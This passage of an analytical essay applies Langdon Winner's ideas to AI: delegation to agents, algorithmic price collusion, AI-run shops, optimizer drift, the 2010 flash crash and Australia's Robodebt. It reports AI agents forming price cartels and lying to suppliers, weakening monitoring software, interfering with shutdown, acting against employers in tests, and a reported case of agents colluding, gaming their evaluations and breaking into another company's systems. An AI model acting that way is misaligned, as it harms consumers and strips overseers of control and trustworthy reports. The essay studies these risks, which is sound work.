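Reverse adaptation is a claim about causes, so it applies equally to the Verdi lover and the follower of feuds if the site changed her because doing so was profitable. In both cases, her contentment is weak evidence that the site is worth her eight hours. Winner's concept does not require a choice between the two viewers, but an engineer cannot write the penalty without one. The company that sells the viewer's time to advertisers will usually decide which version of her counts.

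## Which of the five strategies machines carry out, and which their owners do

The managers Winner described used five strategies: they changed what people wanted, controlled markets, influenced their regulators, found new missions and announced crises. A machine can take over this work only where people have given it something to run, and so far they have given machines much more to run in some places than in others.

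### Advice, tasks and whole operations

An organization may use AI in any of three ways. Its staff may ask a model for advice, which they can ignore. They may assign it a particular task or decision. Or they may hand over a whole operation, including the choice of what to do next. Nobody has a reliable count of how many institutions use AI in each way, but a few cases are well documented.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much research the company delegates to its coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out work over many steps. In October 2026, the agents finished without human help an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes OpenAI's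 caution that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

*OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep the agents. This is strong dependence, but people still choose the research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". Other employers may find less to delegate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)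 reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own office work, none met the standard it sets for an employee.

In January 2026 Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, started a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to check requests for certain treatments before Medicare pays for them. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request, so officially the AI system just gives advice. But Medicare pays the companies a share of what it saves on treatment they judge wasteful. An AI system that recommended more refusals would therefore earn its owner more, unless clinicians or auditors caught the bad ones.

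Delta Air Lines told investors in July 2025 that AI was setting about 3 percent of its domestic fares and that it hoped to raise that share to 20 percent by the end of the year. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, have also adopted generative AI for pricing.

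### Shops run by AI

AI systems still rarely run whole operations, and those they do run are small. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with suppliers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. The model sold employees tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and they talked it into discounts. This influence of customers over the system is the reverse of what Winner worried about, which was systems that manage their customers. Later that year, newer models with better tools did much better.

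In simulation, models now run shops at a profit. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model $500 to run a vending machine business for a simulated year. The company reported in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol ended with an average of $14,428.

Real customers are harder to attract than simulated ones. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models invent businesses and run them on the open internet. The fifteen businesses on its page, which include a same-day printer of funeral programmes, had made 12 sales in total, and each business had lost money. A simulated vending machine comes with passers-by, but a model that starts a website has to attract visitors. Until models can do that, they are more likely to carry out Winner's strategies literally when making decisions delegated to them, especially about prices.

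### How prices stay high without an agreement

Executives of AI companies control markets much as the managers Winner described did. In 2024, for instance, Microsoft agreed to buy all the power from a reactor at Three Mile Island for twenty years if the owner restarted it. Pricing programs have added a way to control markets without a contract.

An example with two shops shows how it works. Economists often use a market in which each item costs $1 to make and shop 1 sells 100 × *A* / (*A* + *B* + 1) items a day. Here *A* is e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) and *B* is e^(4(2 − *p*₂)), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shops' prices. A shop sells more when it is cheaper than its rival, and both lose sales when both are dear. The daily profits work out as follows:

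| | Shop 1's price | Shop 2's price | Shop 1's profit | Shop 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both keep prices high | $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| Shop 1 undercuts | $1.66 | $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

The high price is the one a monopolist who owned both shops would choose. Shop 1 gains $7 on the day it undercuts, but loses $12 on every later day if shop 2 responds with a lasting price war. Undercutting is then a mistake unless the owner values a dollar tomorrow at less than about 40 cents today. Two shopkeepers who understand this can keep prices high without speaking, and customers pay about 30 percent more. Economists call this tacit collusion.

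In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs would learn this on their own. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running score for each price in each situation and gradually favours the prices that have earned the most. Without being told to cooperate, the programs earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a monopolist would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and then both returned to their earlier prices.

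These programs nearly meet the whole test for a literal mechanism. Their objective favoured high prices, no person had to intend those prices, and the high prices faded as the researchers made the programs less patient. But the programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to charge high prices, and a shop that lost money for that many rounds would have changed its software or closed. Fish and colleagues note that critics also thought competitors could easily exploit such programs.

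### Language models as shopkeepers

Language models don't need the long training period, because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of both firms in the same kind of market for 300 rounds at a time. Each copy received past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers instructed each copy to seek long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or retaliation and without telling it that its rival was a computer.

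The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profit, while the second included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both, but they were substantially higher under the first, where total profits came close to a monopolist's. A shop owner could easily write either version without suspecting that the choice would affect what customers paid.

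Fish and colleagues also looked for the reason the models set high prices. Of 239 sentences in the models' plans that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then went back to a point in a finished run, replaced the model's reasoning with a passage that warned of price wars, and ran it again. The new prices were substantially higher, which suggests that the reasoning about price wars helped cause the high prices. The main findings also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

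Researchers disagree about whether this would persist in a real market. Fish and colleagues' results held up when the two firms used different pricing programs. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that most experiments pair agents that are too alike, and finds that collusion weakens when one is less patient than the other. The table of profits shows why this may happen, since an impatient shop takes the $7 now and gives little weight to its losses in the price war that follows. Mild impatience should make little difference, however, and Fish and colleagues still found high prices when they told their models to discount the future.

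A plain instruction may work better. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents told to maximize profit and avoid collusion charged an average of $1.47 and made no extra profit. Adding an encyclopedia's definition of a cartel changed nothing. This is encouraging, but it doesn't quite test the effect of removing the payoff, because high prices would still have been profitable. It does mean that an owner can prevent the pattern with one sentence, so an owner who leaves it out is harder to excuse. Daniel Glad, an official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, made much the same point in a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote: "'The model did it' is not compliance."

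Some models have broken the law more openly, at least in simulation. Andon Labs also runs a version of its test in which several models have vending machines at the same location and can write to one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it recognized at one point that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law, and later moved towards it anyway. It also broke 11 truces. Andon Labs found that the model's successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 did, however, lie to suppliers about what their competitors charged.

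A firm that picked its software by simulated profit would still prefer Opus 5, which made about $1,900 more than Opus 5.5 when each ran a shop alone. Collusion can't explain that difference, because neither had anyone to collude with. Dishonesty also doesn't seem necessary for profit, since GPT-6 Astra made the most money and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

### German petrol

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to the government. Automatic pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu did not know which stations had bought it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and react to rivals faster.

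In the 2020 version of their study, margins rose by about 9 percent on average at stations that adopted the software, but did not rise at adopting stations without nearby competitors. This is the pattern to expect from tacit collusion, since a local monopolist has nobody to collude with. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted and hardly changed if only one did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which suggests that the programs, or the people who adjusted them, had to learn.

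The phrase about people is hard to apply here. Assad and colleagues had data on prices but couldn't see inside the software, so a manager may have noticed that undercutting no longer worked and changed the settings. It is also possible that the programs learned nothing. A station owner who knows that a rival's software will match any price cut within minutes has little to gain from cutting, however simple the software is. Drivers pay more in either case, but only a program that found the strategy itself would be a literal mechanism.

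Pricing software has since become much more common. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites evidence that automatic repricing was widespread on Amazon's marketplace by 2016. It also describes an experiment in which language models with long memories divided a market by each specializing in a product. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and others that found AI's share of pricing jobs has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted it. Those firms may differ from others in many ways, so this can't settle the matter either. A company could settle it by resetting its program's memory at random times in randomly chosen towns and seeing whether prices fell.

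### Who pays for the politics

AI companies and their investors became major political donors in 2025. Leading the Future, a fund that favours light national rules over stricter state ones, raised $125 million that year. Much of it came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who want more safeguards.

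All this fits Winner's second strategy, except that the donors disagree about what they want from politicians. They also don't always get what they want, and the industry doesn't control its regulators. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal, popular with much of the industry, that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments, EconoTimes reported.

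The spending would probably stop if regulation no longer affected profits, so it passes one part of the test. But people decided to give the money and knew what they hoped to get for it. A model may draft the speeches. The models in El and Zou's experiment learned to write misleading campaign statements, but they had no stake in what the winner would do about AI.

A closer parallel comes from OpenAI, which reported in October 2026 that two internal coding agents had weakened software that watches its AI agents for bad behaviour, according to EconoTimes. Such software is a sort of regulator. If the agents weakened it because it was getting in the way of their scores, they would have carried out Winner's second strategy on a small scale, without human lobbyists. They might also have made an ordinary mistake while tidying code. To tell the difference, one would have to repeat the work with no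 gain in score for weakening the safeguards.

### Shortages and races

In October 2025 OpenAI combined Winner's two kinds of crisis, the shortage and the threat. In a submission to the White House, it warned of an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. It asked the government to help build 100 gigawatts a year. The figures were right but selective, because more than four fifths of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which run only part of the time. The gap in actual electricity was therefore smaller than the gap in capacity.

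Even so, there is good evidence that the shortage is real. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions to make sure it will have enough power stations. Its December 2025 auction, for the year beginning June 2027, fell about 6,600 megawatts short of its target. PJM's independent market monitor, which neither sells electricity nor builds data centres, had earlier blamed data centres for most of a steep rise in auction prices.

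The size of the future shortage is much less certain, because the forecasts depend on what developers say they will build. A developer may ask several utilities for power and build in only one place. In 2025 Ohio's regulator let the utility AEP Ohio charge large new data centres for at least 85 percent of the power they had asked for, whether they used it or not. Requests soon fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13, because developers had made many of them when asking cost little.

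This is a rare case in which the pattern shrank after an incentive was removed. But the developers who filed the requests were people, and no program was trying to make the grid look short of power. The utility planners were people too, and they had reason to welcome the requests because a utility earns a return on what it builds.

Talk of a race with China also has some basis. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time, and since 2017 Beijing has had an official plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A government that cares about military power can't ignore this. But companies also cite the race in requests that are only loosely connected with defence. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would be over if Chinese companies could train on copyrighted work and American ones could not. That may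 be correct, but permission to train on such work would also save OpenAI a great deal of money.

Companies in the two countries can now justify their growth by pointing to each other's, as Winner's rival militaries did. Executives and officials make this case. A forecasting program could come to exaggerate its forecasts if, for example, a utility scored it by how much new investment regulators approved. There is no public example of this yet.

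### Keeping the work going

In business, people still carry out the search for a new mission, though the amount of writing on AI risk about systems that resist being switched off might suggest that machines would. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, started in 2017 by mining cryptocurrency. Its founders found other customers for their chips, so the company had other business when the currency they had mostly mined stopped using miners in 2022.

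Early AI agents were sometimes willing to shut down the operation they ran, which NASA's managers never tried to do. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the original version of the shop test, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that couldn't restock its machine sent out notices that the business was closing, then complained when the simulation kept charging it fees.

Later tests found more persistence. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some OpenAI models interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models had misunderstood which instruction took priority, and that they complied once this was clear. Palisade then found that clearer instructions greatly reduced the behaviour but did not always end it. In a separate study that year, Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional offices where they faced replacement or a conflict with their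 assigned goal. Many sometimes acted against their employers, but did so far less when the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict. This result roughly meets the test for a literal mechanism, although the situations were artificial and some models may have guessed that they were.

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, describes a real incident from July 2026 in OpenAI's internal security tests. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, shared out the work and developed objectives beyond their assigned tasks. They tried to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the evaluation worked.

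Nobody at OpenAI intended this, and better test results are an obvious candidate for the benefit. But NASA had finished its job and wanted another, while these agents went much too far in trying to do well at the job they already had. Finding an agent that looks for new work to stay in operation would be different and more worrying.

### Who does what today

The entry for creating needs in the table below draws on the recommender and chatbot experiments. In these experiments, machines created needs in simulated users, but the experiments have not yet shown that this happens with real users.

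| Strategy | Who carries it out today | What would change the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Control markets | People sign the contracts and buy the suppliers. Programs keep prices high by themselves in experiments, and possibly at German petrol stations. | For machines: real prices fall when a company makes its program forgetful or impatient and changes nothing else. For people: records show that managers chose the high prices. |
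| Control politics | Executives, investors and lobbyists. | An AI system with a business target begins to influence its regulators or monitors without instructions, and stops when their decisions no longer affect the target. |
| Find a new mission | Managers. Models sometimes resist interruption in tests. | An AI-run operation finishes its task and finds more work to stay in operation, but closes down when continuing earns it nothing. |
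| Create the needs it serves | Mostly advertisers and product designers. | Over months, real users' wants shift towards what a system supplies, and shift much less under a version that gains nothing from the change. |
| Discover or create a crisis | Executives, utility planners and officials. | A forecasting program overstates a shortage when its score depends on new investment, and stops when its score depends on accuracy. |

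## Whether outcomes can go unchosen when every part is optimizing

A pricing program that keeps prices high produces the result its objective rewards. Technological drift looks like the opposite, because it consists of results that nobody aimed at. An optimizing AI system always has an objective, so one might expect drift to shrink as optimizers take over more of the work. The Skolt herders who bought snowmobiles did not think about what would happen to the reindeer, but a good planning program would have accounted for it if its objective had included tame reindeer.

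However, optimizing for an objective does not by itself protect anything the objective leaves out. So whereas the test for a literal mechanism of reverse adaptation is to look for a pattern that some machine's objective rewards, the test for drift is to look for an outcome that follows from what the machines do but that none of their objectives reward.

A simple test for drift is to imagine that somebody undoes the outcome for free, and to ask whose score falls. If households lost their taste for warm patios, the utility's program would earn less, so that taste is not drift. But suppose a factory dumps mercury to save money, and someone downstream cleans the water at no cost to the factory. The factory loses nothing, because it gained from the dumping and not from the death of the fish, so the dead fish are drift by this test.

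A group of machines may also acquire an aim that none of them started with. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) offers a way to analyze when a group of AI agents behaves like a single agent with a goal of its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 may be such a group. Törnberg adds that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the break-in. Nobody at OpenAI chose the break-in, but it was not drift, because the agents were seeking information about their evaluation.

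### What the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that an optimizer can reduce whatever its objective omits to the lowest possible level. In their model, a person always prefers more of each of several goods. Resources are limited, so more of one good eventually means less of another, and each good has a floor below which it cannot fall. The person gives the machine a score that covers only some of the goods, and the machine maximizes that score. If the process converges, every omitted good ends up at its floor.

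Suppose the machine has settled and some of an omitted good is still left above its floor. The machine could give up a little of that good and use the freed resources for one that counts toward its score. Its score would then go up, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

Suppose a town has 12 units of money for roads, schools and parks, and each is worth the square root of the amount spent on it, so the first unit spent on parks does more good than the fifth. An even split gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, the best the town can do. The town then hands the budget to a program and scores the program on roads and schools alone, because nobody knows how to measure what a park is worth.

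| Roads, schools, parks | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Starting from the even split, the program raises its score from 4 to 4.90 while the true value falls from 6 to 4.90. Having fewer parks does not in itself raise the score, which would stay the same if a rich resident paid for new ones.

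If the town had been overspending on parks, as in the top row, both columns would improve at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled a site that recommends content and got a similar curve. The site's designers score advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but leave out variety and community well-being. Overall value rises, levels off and then drops quickly. A town that reviewed its program during the rise would probably extend the contract.

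The table also shows that better optimizers do not necessarily mean less drift. A clumsy program that stopped at 5, 5, 2 would leave the town about 2 percent below the best possible value, while a perfect one leaves it 18 percent below.

Even so, an 18 percent loss is not a catastrophe, and it would shrink to about a quarter of 1 percent if parks mattered only a tenth as much as roads. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that an omitted good at its floor may do little harm. To prove that outcomes can become arbitrarily bad, they need two more assumptions. The first is that the floor is low enough, which is more plausible for pollution or debt than for parks, since a town can't have fewer than zero parks. The second is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, so that no quantity of roads makes up for endless losses elsewhere.

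In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) go further and argue that for a sufficiently capable system, virtually any fixed objective based only on outcomes leads to catastrophe, because a safe one would require more information about people's wishes than anyone could practically supply. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. An agent that acted at random would get almost no changes accepted, so the danger comes from competence. But they concede that most known cases of *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits a gap in its objective, have been benign, and that people can typically fix the objective.

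This problem predates AI. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for one measurable task can lead an employee to neglect others. But a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may still care about essays, and she has limited time to look for tricks to raise the scores. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that AI agents make the problem much worse because they search systematically for what a measure omits and try things orders of magnitude faster than people do.

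### Thirteen minutes in May

Separately owned systems can also produce a result that is bad by their own objectives. The best-documented case is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. It began in the market for E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The rule looks cautious, since heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

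The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions. They soon resold, often to one another, and each resale added to trading volume. If such firms trade the same 1,000 contracts among themselves ten times in a minute, volume rises by 10,000, and a program like the fund's sells about 900 more, even though no new buyer has appeared.

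In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the regulators' report on what followed. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, and outstanding offers to buy fell to less than 1 percent of that morning's level. The trouble spread to individual shares, where more than 20,000 trades went through at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly recovered.

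It is hard to find an objective that rewarded the crash. The fund was selling, so lower prices hurt it. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading while prices fell did not differ significantly from that of the previous three days. These firms and the slower market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order to sell 75,000.

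People also contributed to the crash. Someone at the fund decided that the program should ignore the price. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation. Economists disagree about how much his orders mattered. If they mattered a lot, the crash was partly caused by someone who wanted lower prices that day, though hardly a collapse on that scale.

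### Four households and a battery

The fund's program followed a fixed rule, but today's AI agents can think ahead. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that helps. Four copies of the same language model each managed a household that had spare electricity by day and needed it at night. They could store power, cut their own use, or draw on a shared reserve that refilled fastest when about half full. The researchers told each agent to keep its own power on but didn't tell it to protect the reserve, and the agents could not communicate.

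When demand stayed within the reserve's maximum refill rate, the agents kept it healthy. When demand exceeded that rate by a fifth, they asked for too much from the start, and the reserve sank below its most productive level within five to seven rounds. All three model families behaved this way. The agents then had less power in later rounds, which was the one thing they had instructions to avoid.

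The researchers also calculated what ideal players would have done. A planner looking after all four households would have kept the reserve going. So would four entirely selfish players, if each valued power in the next round at 95 percent of power now. The agents behaved more like impatient players. They ruined the reserve by pursuing their own ends badly rather than too well, so drift of this kind may become rarer as models get better at planning.

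There is some evidence against that hope. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that whether more sophisticated agents do better or worse as a group depends on how much of a shared resource is available per agent. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents competed for computing power, and some refused to reduce their requests because they expected others to reduce theirs. Telling the agents to put the system's rules ahead of their own tasks reduced the resulting waste but did not end it.

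All these agents ran in simulations. Two of the three models in the energy experiment were small, cheap versions, and its battery refilled the way a fish stock does. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that villagers had shared pastures and irrigation for generations by watching one another and punishing those who took too much. The four household agents couldn't do either, because they couldn't talk or see what the others took.

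### Forecasts that change the traffic

A system can also produce drift by changing the world it learned from. Perdomo and colleagues named one form of this *performative prediction* in 2020. Developers usually fit a model to past data and assume that the future will look similar. If people react to the model's predictions, future data depend on the model. Its makers then have to minimize its average error on data that appear after it goes into use, which they cannot collect beforehand.

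Suppose a navigation app forecasts the delay on a side road. Past data show a delay of 4 minutes, so the app shows 4, more drivers take the road, and the delay rises to 10. The makers retrain the app, and it shows 10. Some drivers then avoid the road, and the delay drops to 7. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the actual delay both settle at 8.

In this example, the real delay is 12 minutes minus half the forecast. If drivers react twice as strongly, so that the delay is 16 minutes minus the whole forecast, it never settles. The app shows 4 and the delay is 12, then it shows 12 and the delay is 4, and so on for as long as the makers retrain it. The people who live on the side road get a traffic jam every other time. Nobody's objective rewards this, and it spoils the app's own accuracy. (An app that gained by making drivers more predictable would have an influence incentive, and the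 result would not be drift.)

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that something similar happens wherever a capable system works among people and programs that can adapt. The harder the system exploits a pattern in their past behaviour, the more reason they have to behave differently. One example in the paper is electrical equipment that responds automatically to prices. Many devices switch off together when power is expensive and switch back on together later, which can create new peaks in demand.

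They also describe five areas in which institutions have adapted. Car insurers began to set premiums by recorded speed and braking, which gave drivers a reason to drive differently, so the scores now affect the behaviour they measure. Universities brought in software to catch plagiarism and rewrote their honour codes. After AI writing tools arrived, software to detect AI text followed, and students looked for ways around it. Online platforms made rules about AI-generated posts, users designed posts to get past the filters, and the platforms added language models to the filters so that they could change the rules faster. Tax agencies and taxpayers similarly adjust to each other's software. In copyright, creators mix AI output with their own work, which makes it hard to say who made what, and courts are still deciding what the law should be.

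People in all five areas noticed a change and responded to it, so they were not helpless, but nobody chose the contest as a whole. For example, no university set out to make its teachers spend their evenings working out who wrote an essay. Trivedi and colleagues drew these cases from other people's research and did not measure how much anyone had lost.

### Could AI see it coming?

Winner thought that people could have foreseen many of the harms of his day if they had looked, and AI makes looking easy. A town could ask a model for the likely side effects of every proposal it considers. Even an inexact forecast can be useful. It would have helped the Skolt to know that reindeer left alone all winter might go wild, even without knowing which families would lose their herds.

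Trivedi and colleagues don't think forecasting can solve the problem, because a powerful new system creates situations that have no precedent in its data, people react to the forecasts themselves, and there are too many possible combinations of reactions to work through. They mention epidemics, where people change their behaviour when they hear the forecast. But a forecast that frightens people into staying at home may prove wrong and still save many lives. Rough forecasts can therefore be very useful, even if their argument rules out complete ones.

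We don't know how good such warnings would be. AI systems now do well in forecasting tournaments, but tournaments only include questions that somebody has already thought of. No published test seems to measure how well AI predicts the side effects of a new technology. A fair test might give a model only documents from before 1961 and ask it how snowmobiles would affect reindeer herding.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) offers a narrower forecast, an index that predicts which aspects of quality a system will neglect, and how badly, before the system is deployed. Someone would still have to think of including parks among those aspects. The same paper argues that as agents gain more tools, the share of their work that evaluation covers falls towards zero.

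### Changing the objective, and testing the rules

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an optimizer can keep improving outcomes if a person regularly rewrites its score to cover the goods that matter most at the time. In the town, a council that checked when the split had reached 5, 5, 2 could add parks to the score after losing only 2 percent. The proof requires that the machine doesn't waste resources and that it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The machine must also not interfere with the rewriting.

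People do correct objectives in practice, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the update that made its model flatter users within days of releasing it, but flattery is easy to notice. In the model, the person sees the state of every good at each review, including goods missing from the score. Designers often leave a good out of the score because they can't observe it, and then a review won't show that it is disappearing.

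Researchers can copy AI agents, so they can test the same group repeatedly, with and without a given change. Winner's contemporaries could not do this with the arrival of snowmobiles in Sevettijärvi. Törnberg proposes placing matched populations of agents under different rules and comparing the results. His example is a scientific journal for AI researchers, in which whoever runs an agent has to earn credits by reviewing papers before submitting any. The proposal is still a research plan. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) provides free software for testing how large groups of agents behave in simple games, including what happens when users copy whichever agents earn the most.

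Tests like these could plausibly have revealed the problem with the shared battery before anyone installed it. They are less reliable when people are part of the system, since simulated students may not cheat the way real students do.

### How long there is to act

The Skolts had about four years between their first snowmobile and their 335th. On May 6, 2010, people in the market had 13 minutes, too little time to meet and decide what to do. The five-second pause worked because the exchange had installed it in advance. Even after the pause, the fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

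In June 2010, regulators approved another safeguard, a rule that halts trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought the exchange's pause had worked well but might be too short if big news broke. Safeguards have not made such events impossible. Kirilenko and colleagues point to a similar episode in the US government bond market in October 2014.

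A trading halt is fairly easy to design because everyone can see the price and knows roughly what it was ten minutes earlier. Most of the changes Winner worried about can't be tracked with a number like that. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can alter an AI system in days, while laws and working habits take months or years to catch up. The town in the example could order its program to stop whenever parks spending fell by 10 percent in a year, but only if it already knew that parks were at risk.

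## Whether people are sleepwalking into AI

A town council can protect its parks from a budget program only if somebody on the council has thought about parks. Winner complained that hardly anybody thinks about such things in time. In his 1983 essay, Winner wrote that people "willingly sleepwalk" through changes to the conditions of their lives. He could have meant any of three things:

- *Ignorance*: people do not know what they are adopting. To show this, a researcher could ask them what the system does, tell them the truth and see whether they change their minds.
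- *Neglect*: people know enough to ask questions but never discuss them. The evidence would be in the records of the decision, where there would be warnings on file and no sign that anyone had weighed them.
- *Powerlessness*: people discuss the matter and would rather do something else, but can't. Here one would look for whatever stopped them, such as a superior or a competitor, and see whether they act once it is gone.

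Powerless people are not really sleepwalking, and the three conditions need different remedies. A clear explanation may correct ignorance, but it does not help someone who already understands the problem and has no say in it.

### Dividing by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved all three. Welfare benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with the annual figures employers gave the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, a program spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered, often a whole year.

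Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing in those 13 fortnights. The program divides $26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight of the year. If the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (a made-up but typical rule), the program calculates that she was entitled to only $50 a fortnight. By that calculation, she owes $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850. The department could then add a 10 percent penalty.

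Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

*Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023) reprints the overview from the judge-led inquiry into the scheme. The government had planned to check 866,857 possible overpayments and expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years. By late January 2017, the department had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

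Robodebt did not require AI. Its program divided by 26, and had no objective or strategies of its own. The case is useful here because it shows what the people around an automated system knew and did.

### Who was asleep?

Government lawyers and others warned about averaging several times:

- In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong.
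- In February 2015, officials told the two ministers responsible that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for the cabinet said that it needed none and did not mention averaging.
- Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because an average could not prove them. The Department of Human Services dealt with those cases and went on averaging.
- In August 2018, an outside law firm sent draft advice that averaging was not permissible. Nobody had it put into final form or acted on it.
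- In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior law officer, gave similar advice. The government stopped relying on averages alone that November.

The cabinet does seem to have been ignorant when it approved the scheme, but officials had kept it ignorant. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

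There was also plenty of neglect. The Royal Commission found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been" in whether the scheme was legal. Nobody seems to have considered the legal grounds for the 10 percent penalty. The department consulted no welfare groups and didn't properly evaluate its own pilots. Only about 40 percent of people in the pilots had made contact, so the department could have predicted that most people would end up with an averaged debt.

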